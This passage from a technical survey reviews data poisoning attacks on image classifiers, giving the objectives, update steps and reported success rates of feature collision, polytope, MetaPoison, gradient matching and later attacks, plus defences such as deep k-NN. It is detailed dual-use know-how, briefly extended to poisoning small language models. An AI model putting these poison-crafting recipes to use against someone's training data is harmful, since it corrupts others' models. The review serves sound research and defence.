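An indiscriminate attacker has to change many predictions, whereas Koh and Liang's attacker needed to change only one. If the victim trains every layer, there is also no fixed feature extractor to exploit. Lu, Kamath and Yu addressed this problem in their 2022 paper. Earlier methods mostly optimised poisons one at a time, but theirs could optimise tens of thousands together, using second-derivative information to anticipate the victim's response.

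The damage was still small. On MNIST, poisons equal to 3% of the training set lowered accuracy by just under three percentage points for logistic regression and about one point for a convolutional network.

In 2023 the same researchers returned to Mei and Zhu's idea of choosing the wrong model first. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker begins by corrupting the parameters of a trained network directly until it performs badly. The attacker then searches for poisons that would make training stay at those parameters. This avoids the nested optimisation, because the parameters no longer move while the attacker adjusts the poisons. The poisons only have to cancel the pull of the clean data:

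$$g_{\text{clean}}(w^*) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w^*) = 0.$$

The two $g$ terms are the average gradients of the loss on the clean data and on the poisons, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisons per clean example. The attack, Gradient Canceling, did considerably more damage than earlier ones. For a neural network, cancelling the gradients makes $w^*$ a point where training could stop, but training from random starting values may end up elsewhere.

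### How much poison a given model requires

The cancelling condition also yields a lower bound on the budget. Logistic regression shows how. For an input $x$ with label $y$ of +1 or −1, let $s = y\,w^*\!\cdot x$, which is positive if the wrong model $w^*$ classifies the example correctly. If we multiply the cancelling condition by $w^*$, each example contributes

$$-\frac{s}{1+e^{s}}.$$

Examples that $w^*$ misclassifies contribute positive amounts, which the poisons have to offset with negative ones. But no poison can contribute less than about −0.28, however extreme its input, because a poison that $w^*$ classifies correctly by a wide margin has almost no loss and so contributes almost nothing. If the clean examples contribute $G$ on average, the attacker therefore needs $\varepsilon \ge G/0.28$.

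Suppose $w^*$ misclassifies half the clean examples, with $s = -1$ for those and $s = 1$ for the rest. Then $G$ is about 0.23, and the attacker needs at least 83 poisons for every 100 clean examples. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, attacks came close to the chosen parameters only when the budget exceeded the threshold.

The bound applies to particular parameters, not to a particular loss of accuracy. Halving every weight in the example leaves all the predictions unchanged but lowers the threshold from 83 poisons to 22. An attacker who only wants the errors can therefore look for a model that makes them but needs fewer poisons. The attack may also need more poisons than the threshold, because they must cancel the clean gradient in every direction, not just along $w^*$.

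### Where indiscriminate attacks stand

In these experiments, optimised poisons greatly reduced the accuracy of small, simple models but had little effect on networks trained in full on larger datasets. The comparison on the digits 1, 5 and 6 is the most direct evidence, since both models had the same amount of training data and the same number of poisons, but the attacker could optimise far better against logistic regression. Most of the largest effects also came from training sets of a few hundred examples and poisoning budgets of 15% to 20%. The pattern reflects only known attacks, and a better attack on networks could weaken it, as Gradient Canceling already has to some extent.

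Recent work has not settled the question. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses label flipping, not optimised inputs, to represent indiscriminate attacks. Neural tangent generalization attacks, which *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reviews, slightly alter the whole training set so that a network trained on it does badly on clean inputs. They treat the victim as an infinitely wide network. The result of training such a network has a formula, which the attacker can differentiate without running any training. These attacks suit someone who wants to make their own published data useless for training, but they don't show what an attacker could do with control of only 1% of someone else's training set.

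## Feature collision: the 2018 attack with correctly labelled images

Koh and Liang changed the prediction on a chosen test image by altering one training image, but this worked on only 57% of their targets. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues attempted the same task with a simpler method. Their attacker tries to make a classifier give one test image a chosen wrong label, without altering that image or controlling any labels. The attack relies on the victim to collect a slightly altered picture and label it correctly.

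Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to classify a particular image of a fish as a dog. In feature collision, they alter a photograph of a dog so that it still looks like a dog to people, but the network computes almost the same features for it as for the fish. An annotator correctly labels the altered photograph "dog". The classifier then learns to assign that label to those features, so it classifies the fish as a dog too.

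Suciu and colleagues had described a similar attack, StingRay, earlier that year. The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted Shafahi and colleagues' paper, though one reviewer's main concern was how much the two attacks overlapped (NIPS, 2018). But in the StingRay experiments, poisons made up at least 12.5% of every small batch of training images, whereas Shafahi and colleagues used far fewer poisons.

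### Making the poison

Let $t$ be the target, $b$ the base image, and $f(x)$ the features that the network computes for an image $x$ just before its last layer. The attacker looks for the poison

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2.$$

The term with $f$ measures how far the poison is from the target in feature space. The other term measures how far the poison is from the base image in pixel space, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A larger $\beta$ makes the poison look more like the base image but match the target's features less closely. The formula doesn't involve the victim's training set or training process, so the attacker doesn't have to solve a bilevel problem or retrain a model.

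The attacker starts from the base image and repeats two steps:

1. Move the image a little in the direction that brings its features closer to the target's: $\hat{x} = x - \lambda \nabla_x \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the step size.
2. Pull the result back towards the base image: $x = (\hat{x} + \lambda\beta b)/(1 + \lambda\beta)$.

The pull is a weighted average. If $\lambda\beta$ is 0.25, the new image is 80% $\hat{x}$ and 20% base image. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the steps up to 1,000 times in their experiment on dogs and fish, and stopped early if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. Three units was the smallest distance between any two of their training images.

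### Why a small change can move the features so far

Evasion attacks also rely on small changes to an image having large effects inside a network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes this to the large number of input values in an image, because tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the output.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. The attacker raises every number with a positive weight by 2/255 and lowers every other number by 2/255. Nobody would notice the change to the image, but the feature shifts by 3,072 × 2/255, or about 24. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the feature would typically shift by only about 0.4.

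A shift of 24 is large compared with the difference in this feature between two ordinary images. Suppose each number in a frog image differs by 64/255 from the matching number in an airplane image. If the weights are unrelated to either image, most of these differences cancel out too, and the feature differs by only about 14. The attacker can remove that difference by changing each number in the frog image by just over 1/255.

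In this example, the exact solution to the objective is to change every number by $D/(3{,}072 + \beta)$, where $D$ is the size of the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Shafahi and colleagues used for images of this size, this change closes almost the whole gap. A $\beta$ of 3,072 would leave half of it open.

A real poison has to match many features at once. InceptionV3, the network in the dog and fish experiment, has 2,048 of them. But a photograph at its standard input size of 299 × 299 pixels has about 268,000 numbers to adjust, or about 131 for each feature. Consistent with this, Shafahi and colleagues needed fewer iterations when the base image had a higher resolution.

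Network features aren't simple sums, so the example only illustrates the idea. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on real networks by scaling the same pictures to different resolutions. Evasion attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions. The researchers left open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the design of the networks. Evasion is also easier than collision, because an evasive image only has to cross a boundary, not match a whole list of features.

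### One poison among 1,801 images

Shafahi and colleagues first attacked transfer learning. Like Koh and Liang, they trained only the last layer of InceptionV3, on 900 dog images and 900 fish images. They removed test images that also appeared in the training set, because an attacker could otherwise use the same picture as both base and target. This left 698 dog images and 401 fish images in the test set.

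The researchers targeted each of these 1,099 images in turn. For each target, they made one poison from a test image of the other class, added it to the training set with its correct label, and retrained the last layer from random weights. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets, and the classifier gave the wrong label a median probability of 99.6%. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and by at most 0.4. A defence such as RONI, which looks for training examples that reduce accuracy, would have little to detect.

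A NIPS reviewer objected to the comparison between this 100% and Koh and Liang's 57%, because the two attacks limited the changes to the image in different ways. In their supplement, Shafahi and colleagues report a version of the attack that changes no pixel value by more than 2/255 and still succeeds every time. Koh and Liang's limit was tighter still, and they altered an existing training image instead of adding a new one. Feature collision clearly worked better on this task, but some of its advantage may come from these differences.

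### Why it worked every time

The attack succeeds only if the classifier learns the poison's label and the target ends up on the same side of the decision boundary as the poison.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the last layer having more weights (2,048) than there are training images (1,801). With more unknowns than equations, training can find weights that give every image, including the poison, its assigned label. They state that this holds as long as no image appears twice, though strictly it also requires that no image's features are a weighted sum of the others'. In every experiment, the classifier fit all the training images with almost no loss.

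A classifier can fit the poison without giving the target the same label. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the target also gets the poison's label if it is closer to the poison, in feature space, than the poison is to the decision boundary. If the target is 3 units from the poison and the boundary is 4 units from the poison, the target must be on the poison's side. If the boundary is only 2 units from the poison, it could pass between them. An almost exact collision therefore leaves the classifier little room to separate the two images.

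When the researchers added 900 cats as a third class, one poison image was still enough for each of 100 randomly chosen targets. They extended the counting argument to this case by noting that three classes have 6,144 weights. But only the differences between classes affect a prediction, which leaves 4,096 free weights. Each image also has to score higher for its own class than for two others, which makes about 5,400 conditions. With more conditions than free weights, counting no longer guarantees a perfect fit. The attack probably worked anyway because InceptionV3's features already separate dogs, fish and cats well, so the poison was the only image that was hard to fit.

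Adding the poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. Some of this rotation may not come from the poison, because many different boundaries fit the data and training starts from random weights, so two runs on clean data could also end at different angles. A rotation this large can leave accuracy almost unchanged if it is in directions along which ordinary images hardly vary. Koh and Liang had found that their poisons worked in such directions.

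Shafahi and colleagues warn that attacks on transfer learning won't generally succeed every time, and later results support this. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried feature collision on a frozen ResNet-18, training only its last layer on 2,500 images of ten classes, with a poisoning budget of 1%. They chose targets by how confident the model had been in the correct label throughout clean training. The attack succeeded on 28.4% of the targets with the lowest confidence and 1.2% of those with the highest. ResNet-18 has only 512 features, far fewer than the number of training images, so the low rates fit the explanation based on counting weights. However, the network, classes and images also differed from those in the 2018 experiment.

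### When every layer can change

If the victim retrains the whole network, the features can change. Shafahi and colleagues studied this case with a small version of AlexNet, an older image network. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32-pixel images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. They first trained the network on clean data until it classified 74.5% of test images correctly. They then added poisons and trained all the layers for ten more passes through the data at a low learning rate.

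A single poison image failed. In the paper's example, the target is an airplane and the base image is a frog. Before retraining, the poison and the target had nearly the same features, so the collision itself had worked. Retraining hardly moved the boundary in the last layer, but it moved the poison's features back among those of other frogs and left the target's among those of the airplanes.

Their explanation is that the poison exploits flaws in the early layers, which compute the wrong features for a slightly altered frog. Because the poison is labelled "frog", training on it corrects the flaws that the attack relies on. Developers do much the same on purpose in adversarial training, a defence against evasion in which they train a network on altered images with the correct labels.

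### Watermarks and varied base images

To stop the network from separating the poison from the target, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into the base image before optimising it:

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1-\gamma)\, b.$$

This is called a watermark, and $\gamma$ is its opacity. At 30% opacity, each pixel is 30% airplane and 70% frog. The poison contains part of the target image, so the two images share features that retraining can't easily remove.

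Shafahi and colleagues also used many poisons, each made from a different base image. To resist the attack, the network would have to learn features that distinguish the target from all of the poisons at once. They found that when the base images were varied enough, their network didn't learn such features, and retraining pulled the target's features towards the base class along with those of the poisons.

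The attacks used between 1 and 70 poisons, with 30 random trials for each number. The success rate rose with the number of poisons. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, about 60% of the attacks made the network classify a chosen bird image as a dog. Given only 30 trials, the true rate could be between about 40% and 75%. Attacks using watermarks of 20% opacity succeeded less often.

The successful attacks on the two kinds of training worked in different ways:

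| | Only the last layer trained | Every layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Network | InceptionV3, 2,048 features | Small AlexNet, 192 features |
| Clean training images | 1,800 in two classes | 50,000 in ten classes |
| Poisons per target | 1 | 50, with watermarks |
| Rotation of the boundary | 23 degrees on average | A fraction of a degree |
| Why the target changes class | The boundary moves past it | Its features move across the boundary |
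| Success rate | 100% | About 60% for birds and dogs |

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that full retraining is much harder to attack than transfer learning. A NIPS reviewer considered the evidence for this weak, because the two experiments also used different networks and datasets, and suggested running both kinds of training on CIFAR-10. The objection still stood after the researchers replied, and it matters because 192 features can't fit 50,000 images the way 2,048 can fit 1,801. A single poison might therefore have failed on CIFAR-10 even with the feature extractor frozen. There is better evidence for how the attack works under full retraining, since the researchers compared the features before and after retraining and found that they had moved.

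### Leaving out one ingredient

The attack on full retraining combines watermarks, varied base images and the optimisation that produces the collision. To find out whether it needs all three, Shafahi and colleagues left out one at a time, using 50 poisons against an airplane:

- **With all three**, the attack succeeded, mostly during the first pass through the data.
- **With one base image for all 50 poisons**, it failed. They compare this to adversarial training, since the network sees many altered versions of the same frog and learns to classify them correctly.
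- **Without optimisation**, it failed, so blending in the target wasn't enough by itself.
- **Without watermarks**, it failed as well.

The paper illustrates this with plots of the features for a single target, which the network gave only about a 70% probability of being an airplane. The plots don't show how much each ingredient adds to the success rate over many targets. The watermark may be unnecessary in other settings. A NIPS reviewer pointed out that Suciu and colleagues had reported poisoning similar networks without one, although with a much larger share of poisons in each batch.

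### Targets that are easier to flip

Shafahi and colleagues expected unusual images to be easier targets. An outlier lies far from the rest of its class, so poisoning can change how the network classifies it without causing many other errors. They attacked the 50 airplane images that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence, using 50 poisoned frog images each time. The attack worked on 70% of them, compared with 53% of randomly chosen airplane images. If the 53% comes from 30 trials, like the other rates in that experiment, the difference could be due to chance.

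Xu and colleagues give stronger evidence that some targets are much easier than others, but they also found that the network's final confidence can be a misleading guide to which ones are easy. They tested a later attack on airplane images that a clean network classified with near certainty at the end of training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on images that the network had classified correctly almost throughout training, and 91% of the time on images that it had got wrong more often. All of these images had high final confidence, so the result doesn't contradict the 2018 finding about low-confidence images. Choosing an easy target only helps an attacker who doesn't mind which image the network gets wrong, so it doesn't help someone who wants a particular person to pass a face-recognition check.

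### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs the network's architecture and weights to compute $f$. Zhu and colleagues point out that two images with almost the same features in one network may have quite different features in another. One NIPS reviewer called it "somewhat weird" to assume that the attacker has the model but not the training data, and wanted tests in which the attacker had no access to the model.

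The assumption is reasonable for the experiment on dogs and fish, which used a public feature extractor. It is harder to defend for full retraining, where the attacker knows the weights of a classifier that the victim has already trained for the same task and continues to train. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, note that the network had learned from the same CIFAR-10 images before the poisons were added, so the attacker is in effect tampering with only the last few passes of training. A company could face this attack if it regularly updates a model whose weights have leaked or are public.

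An attacker can't know the starting weights of a victim who trains from scratch. In later tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision almost never worked on networks trained from random weights. The paper describes its own experiment as end-to-end training, which here does not mean training from scratch. According to Zhao and colleagues, the attack's effect also gradually wears off if the victim retrains the network on new clean data.

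### Whether the poisons are clean

The changes in the transfer-learning attack with the 2/255 limit are too small to see. The watermarks alter images much more. If two images differ by 64/255 in every pixel value, a 30% watermark of one over the other changes each value by about 19/255, nearly ten times that limit.

Shafahi and colleagues judged that a 30% watermark was often hard to recognise in such small images, and that an unsuspecting annotator would almost certainly still label the picture "frog". They found a 50% watermark noticeable. They acknowledged that the frogs used against airplanes didn't always look clean, and that the dogs used against birds looked better. They provided sample images but didn't test these impressions on annotators. For larger photographs, they suggested making the target a natural part of the scene, such as an airplane flying behind a frog.

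Other researchers have found poisons that are clearly not clean. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the attack, one poison that had started as a cat was no longer recognisable. The original objective allows this because it penalises changes to the image without limiting their size. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the number of features that each poison has to match, which can make the optimisation draw the target into the image. In one of their examples, where the poisons had to match the target's features in several networks at once, a fish's tail appeared in one poisoned image and almost a whole fish in another.

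In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people notice poisons. They gave 48 professional annotators 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, of which 10% were poisoned. When the attack changed the image but not the label, the annotators missed over 86% of the poisons, hardly better than guessing. This is an average over five attacks, so it may not hold for feature collision with strong watermarks. The annotators also had to judge whether the image itself was clean, not just whether its label looked correct. A poison with visible traces of tampering can still get the label the attacker needs if the annotator only has to name what is in the picture. *SAGE*, which still used feature collision as a test attack in 2026, cites these results as a reason not to rely on quick visual checks.

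Poisons that look normal to people can still stand out in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, repeated the watermark attack and compared each training image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. A poisoned frog is labelled "frog", but most of its neighbours are airplanes because the attacker placed it near them. This check identified 799 of 800 poisons.

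## Later attacks with correctly labelled images

Feature collision works best when the attacker knows the victim's feature extractor and the victim doesn't retrain it. In 2019 and 2020, researchers published four targeted attacks that depend less on these conditions and don't change any labels. Convex polytope and bullseye polytope can work against a feature extractor the attacker has never seen. MetaPoison and gradient matching work on networks trained from scratch.

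### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues designed the convex polytope attack to work on networks unknown to the attacker, where a feature collision may fail. The attack places several poisons around the target in feature space instead of at the same point.

A drawing shows why this works. If the target is a dot on a sheet of paper and one poison is 1 cm to its right, a straight line can pass between them and put them in different classes, however close they are. If there are instead two poisons, one 3 cm to the left of the target and one 3 cm to the right, no straight line can have both poisons on one side and the target on the other, even though the poisons are three times as far away. Three poisons form the corners of a triangle, and any line with all three on one side has everything inside the triangle on that side too. A convex polytope is the same kind of shape with any number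 of corners and dimensions.

A linear classifier gives the features $z$ a score $w \cdot z + b$ and predicts the poisons' class if the score is positive. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. For example, if three poisons have scores of 2, 1 and 4 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the target's score is 2.1. So if all the poisons have positive scores, the target does too, and the classifier assigns it to their class. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse: if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier separates it from all the poisons.

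The attacker trains several substitute networks and looks for poisons $p_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \frac{\big\|f_i(t) - \sum_j c_{ij}\, f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}.$$

Here $f_i$ gives the features in substitute network $i$, $t$ is the target, and the weights $c_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to 1 within each network. The attacker alternates between finding the best weights and adjusting the poisons' pixels, keeping each poison within a perturbation bound. Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, makes each substitute behave like many slightly different networks.

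The guarantee rarely applies exactly. Five poisons in a space of several hundred dimensions form a shape with at most four dimensions, so in an unseen network the target will almost certainly lie outside it. The attack then depends on the target being close to the shape, which is still easier to achieve than being close to a single poison.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10. The victims started from networks trained on 48,000 images and retrained only the last layer on another 500. The attacker altered five of the 500, all ships, so that the victim would classify a chosen frog as a ship. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.1 of its range, or about 26 out of 255. They tried 50 frogs against eight victim networks. Six of the networks had the same architectures as the attacker's 18 substitutes but different weights, and two had architectures that the attacker hadn't used.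 The success rate was close to 50% or higher on most of the eight, while the rate for feature collision using the same substitutes never exceeded 50%.

Surrounding the target in the last layer's features almost never worked when the victim retrained every layer. Surrounding it in the features of several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% on the four architectures the attacker had used as substitutes. GoogLeNet, which differs more from those four, remained very difficult to attack.

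### Centring the target

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, pointed out that the attacker gains nothing under Zhu's objective by continuing once the target is just inside the polytope. In the drawing, a target only 1 mm inside the right-hand poison counts as fully enclosed. Another network arranges the features slightly differently, and a shift of 2 mm would put that target outside. A target midway between the poisons would have to shift more than 3 cm.

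Bullseye polytope gives all $k$ poisons the same weight, $1/k$, so that the attack moves the poisons' average onto the target. This removes the slow search for weights that convex polytope requires. Making five poisons in 4,000 steps took an average of 1,002 minutes with convex polytope and 47 minutes with bullseye polytope.

The gain could have come from fixing the weights rather than from making them equal. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with nine sets of unequal fixed weights. More equal weights generally gave higher success rates, especially on unfamiliar architectures, which supports the argument for centring. The weights found by the convex polytope attack are about as uneven as if only three of the five poisons contributed.

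On the same frog and ship images and the same networks, a version of the attack that averages over three random dropout patterns beat convex polytope by a modest 7 percentage points when the victim retrained only the last layer. That figure is an average over the course of the optimisation. When the victim retrained every layer, the same version was ahead by 27 points after 1,500 steps.

Aghakhani and colleagues also varied the conditions, in tests where the victim retrained only the last layer:

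- **Class pair.** The attack succeeded in 47% of trials with frogs and ships, but in 41% over all 90 pairs of classes, with five targets each. The pair that Zhu and colleagues had picked at random was a little easier than average.
- **Number of poisons.** Three poisons succeeded in 28% of trials and ten in 58%.
- **Perturbation bound.** The success rate rose from 4.5% at a bound of 0.01 to 33% at 0.03. It then stayed at 40% to 43% for every bound from 0.05 to 0.3.
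- **Training data.** In the main tests, the substitutes had learned from the same 48,000 images as the victim's feature extractor. With no images in common, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time.

The last result limits the claim that these attacks work on unknown networks. The attacker does not need the victim's weights or even its architecture, but the attack succeeds much less often without the data used to train the feature extractor. The geometric argument also requires the victim to classify every poison with its assigned label, and in the tests with five poisons, the victims did so for only 84% of them.

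Targeted attacks usually aim at one exact image, but photographs of the same car vary in angle. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore centred the poisons on the average features of five photographs of the same car. In tests on 14 cars, the attack worked on about half of the photographs taken from other angles. This success rate was 16 percentage points higher than when aiming at a single photograph, and the attack still used only five poisons.

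### Simulating a few steps of training

The polytope attacks need a trained feature extractor to aim at. *MetaPoison* drops this requirement by going back to the bilevel problem and working out how training will respond to the poisons. Muñoz-González and colleagues had already differentiated through many training steps. MetaPoison uses only two:

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w_0), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w_1).$$

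Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a mixture of clean images and poisons. The attacker computes the loss on the target with the wrong label at $w_2$, differentiates it back through both steps to the poisons' pixels, and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. Two steps can be enough because the attacker mainly needs to know which way to change the pixels. In the line fit from earlier sections, taking two steps from $w = 0$ gives an estimate of −0.12 for the rate at which $w$ changes as the poison moves, which is half the true rate of −0.24 but has the right sign.

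Poisons designed on one network tend to work only on that network at that stage of training. The attacker therefore uses 24 networks at different stages, from one with random weights to one that has made 23 passes through the data. Each update to the poisons reduces the average loss over all 24. The networks then train for one more pass, and any that reaches the end of the schedule restarts from new random weights. The poisons therefore have to steer the victim's training toward the attacker's goal whatever its starting weights and however far training has gone. Making 500 poisons took the equivalent of about six hours on one graphics processor.

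When the victim retrained every layer of a CIFAR-10 network, MetaPoison reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images and no watermarks, compared with about 60% for feature collision with 50 watermarked poisons. A plot of one successful attack showed the poisons' features well away from the target's, so MetaPoison doesn't work by collision. A defence that looks for training images surrounded by another class in feature space may therefore miss its poisons.

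In the tests on training from scratch, the attacker altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 and shifting the colours slightly. The researchers chose ten targets for each pair of classes and trained six victim models per target. The success rate was between 40% and 90% for every architecture and pair of classes they tried. The attack made ResNet20 classify target birds as dogs 72% of the time, while feature collision never succeeded at this task.

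They also uploaded a poisoned CIFAR-10 to Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier without revealing its network or training method. They had designed the poisons on an ordinary ResNet20. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, more than 15% of attacks succeeded, though this estimate comes from only 20 models.

Because MetaPoison works directly on the loss, an attacker can use it for other goals. For example, someone could submit altered photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system so that it later fails to recognise them. The researchers simulated this with birds and airplanes by altering images from the target's own class. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the victim models misclassified the target in 100% of trials for birds and 95% for airplanes.

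### Matching the gradient

Each MetaPoison update requires training steps on clean and poisoned data in all 24 networks. *Witches' Brew* estimates that this would take more than 500 GPU-days on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. It instead proposes gradient matching, which takes less than four GPU-hours.

An attacker who controlled labels could insert the target with the wrong one, and its gradient would then change the weights in favour of the mistake. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter correctly labelled images until training on them changes the weights in nearly the same way. Let $g_t$ be the gradient, with respect to the network's weights, of the loss on the target with the wrong label. Let $g_p$ be the sum of the corresponding gradients for the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

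$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

Suppose the network has two weights and $g_t = (3, 4)$. Some unaltered dog images have the gradient $(4, -3)$. The dot product with $g_t$ is $12 - 12 = 0$, so training on these images has almost no effect on the loss on the mislabelled target. The attacker alters the images until their gradient is $(4, 3)$. This gradient and $g_t$ both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and $\mathcal{B}$ is 0.04. A gradient descent step of size 0.01 on the altered images changes the weights by $(-0.04, -0.03)$, which changes the target's loss by about $3 \times (-0.04) + 4 \times (-0.03) = -0.24$. Training on the target itself with the wrong label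 would have changed it by almost the same amount, −0.25.

The clean images also affect each step. If they contribute a gradient of $(-2, -3)$, the total is $(2, 0)$ and the loss on the mislabelled target falls by only 0.06. If their gradient is large enough in the same direction, the loss rises. *Witches' Brew* proves that the loss falls at every step as long as the total gradient has a positive cosine with $g_t$ and the steps are small enough.

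The attacker can't guarantee this condition, because they align the gradients at only one set of weights, taken from a network they have already trained, while the victim's network passes through many others during training. In a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, the average cosine stayed positive throughout training, while in a clean run it turned negative after the early phase. The alignment therefore carried over to new weights in that experiment, but there is no proof that it always does.

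The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, which vary too much during training for the attacker to match them everywhere. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only one trained network and the poisons. The attacker doesn't have to process the clean data or know exactly what it contains.

Victims often augment their training data by randomly shifting, cropping and flipping the images. With a 1% budget and a perturbation bound of 16 out of 255, gradient matching succeeded every time when the victim didn't augment its data, but only 32.5% of the time when it did. Against victims that did, the success rate rose to 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poisons.

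The main comparison used ten random targets and eight newly trained victims per target, again with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. On ResNet-18 with a bound of 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, MetaPoison in 42.5%, the bullseye objective in about 4% and feature collision in about 1%. On a shallower six-layer network with a bound of 32, gradient matching succeeded in 86%, the bullseye objective in 79% and feature collision in 52.5%. Feature-space attacks can therefore work on a network trained from scratch if it is shallow and the attacker is allowed to change the images more.

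On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images with a bound of 8 flipped the target in 80% of trials on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In five runs against Google's service, with one target, a 0.1% budget and a bound of 32, the wrong label came first once and was among the top five labels every time.

### Comparing the reported success rates

These are CIFAR-10 results from the papers that introduced each attack, with 1% of the victim's training images poisoned in every case:

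| Attack | What the victim trains | Bound (out of 255) | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope | Last layer, 500 images | 26 | 50 targets × 8 networks | Near or above 50% on most networks |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer, 500 images | 26 | 50 targets × 8 networks | 47% |
| MetaPoison | ResNet20 from scratch, 50,000 images | 8, plus colour shift | 10 targets × 6 runs | 72% |
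| Gradient matching | ResNet-18 from scratch, 50,000 images | 16 | 10 targets × 8 runs | 90% |

Each of these papers shows that its attack works in the setting it tested, and by 2020 they had shown that training from scratch doesn't protect a network from clean-label poisoning. But the table can't be used to rank the attacks, because the experiments differ in almost every other way. For example, MetaPoison's success rate fell from 72% to 42.5% in *Witches' Brew*, which used a different network and trained the victims with data augmentation, which MetaPoison's default set-up leaves out.

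The number of trials can also be misleading. Eighty runs on ten targets are weaker evidence than 80 runs on 80 targets, because all eight victim models for a target train on the same poisons. Xu and colleagues also found that some targets are much easier than others, so a different ten could have given a noticeably different average.

### Attacks since 2020

Gradient matching usually starts from randomly chosen base images, and some make better poisons than others. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) instead generate suitable base images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through many small corrections. At each correction they steer the picture towards the poisons' class and, much more weakly, towards a low gradient-matching loss. Steering more strongly towards a low loss could spoil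 the picture or push it into the target's class. They then run ordinary gradient matching on the generated images and keep the poisons with the lowest loss.

According to Souri and colleagues, gradient matching alone needs several hundred poisons to flip one CIFAR-10 target reliably, even with a perturbation bound of 16. Their version achieved higher success rates with far fewer poisons, and people who inspected the generated images judged the labels correct. The method suits an attacker who posts new images online and can expect the victim to collect only a handful.

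The older attacks are still the usual test cases. *SAGE*, published in October 2026, tests its defence against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, along with several newer backdoor attacks. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and no defence, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials when the victim model reused a feature extractor known to the attacker. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% to 100% when the victim model was trained from scratch. Each setting had 20 trials.

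MetaPoison looks only two training steps ahead, partly because differentiating through a whole training run seemed impractical for a deep network. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) differentiates through a whole 12-pass training run on CIFAR-10. Its attack is indiscriminate and isn't clean-label, since the attacker can choose labels and change pixels to any valid value. Altering 2.5% of 40,000 training images lowered test accuracy by 14%, from 92.4% on clean data, while Gradient Canceling lowered it by less than 1%. This result suggests that weak attacks accounted for much of deep networks' apparent resistance to indiscriminate poisoning when the attacker controls only a small share of the training data.

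Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, use Koh and Liang's influence functions, with a faster approximation that can handle a whole network. The attacker picks the 100 of 45,000 training images with the most useful influence on the target and makes small changes to their pixels. In 2,000 runs on CIFAR-10, the share in which the network predicted the attacker's chosen class rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because Rosser and colleagues paired each of 200 test images with all ten classes, so in 200 runs the network already predicted the chosen class. In the other 1,800, the attack changed the prediction to the chosen class at least 547 times, or 30%.

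That rate is well below those for gradient matching, although the budget was only 0.2%. The victim trained on the altered images for only one pass, starting from weights the attacker knew, which is much easier to attack than training from scratch. The poisons transferred only weakly between two network architectures. Rosser and colleagues also tried the method on small language models, where it worked best at strengthening behaviour the model had already learned. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that reliable changes were confined to images, and that the effects on transformers and language models shrank with longer training.

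## What happened when the attacks were retested under common conditions

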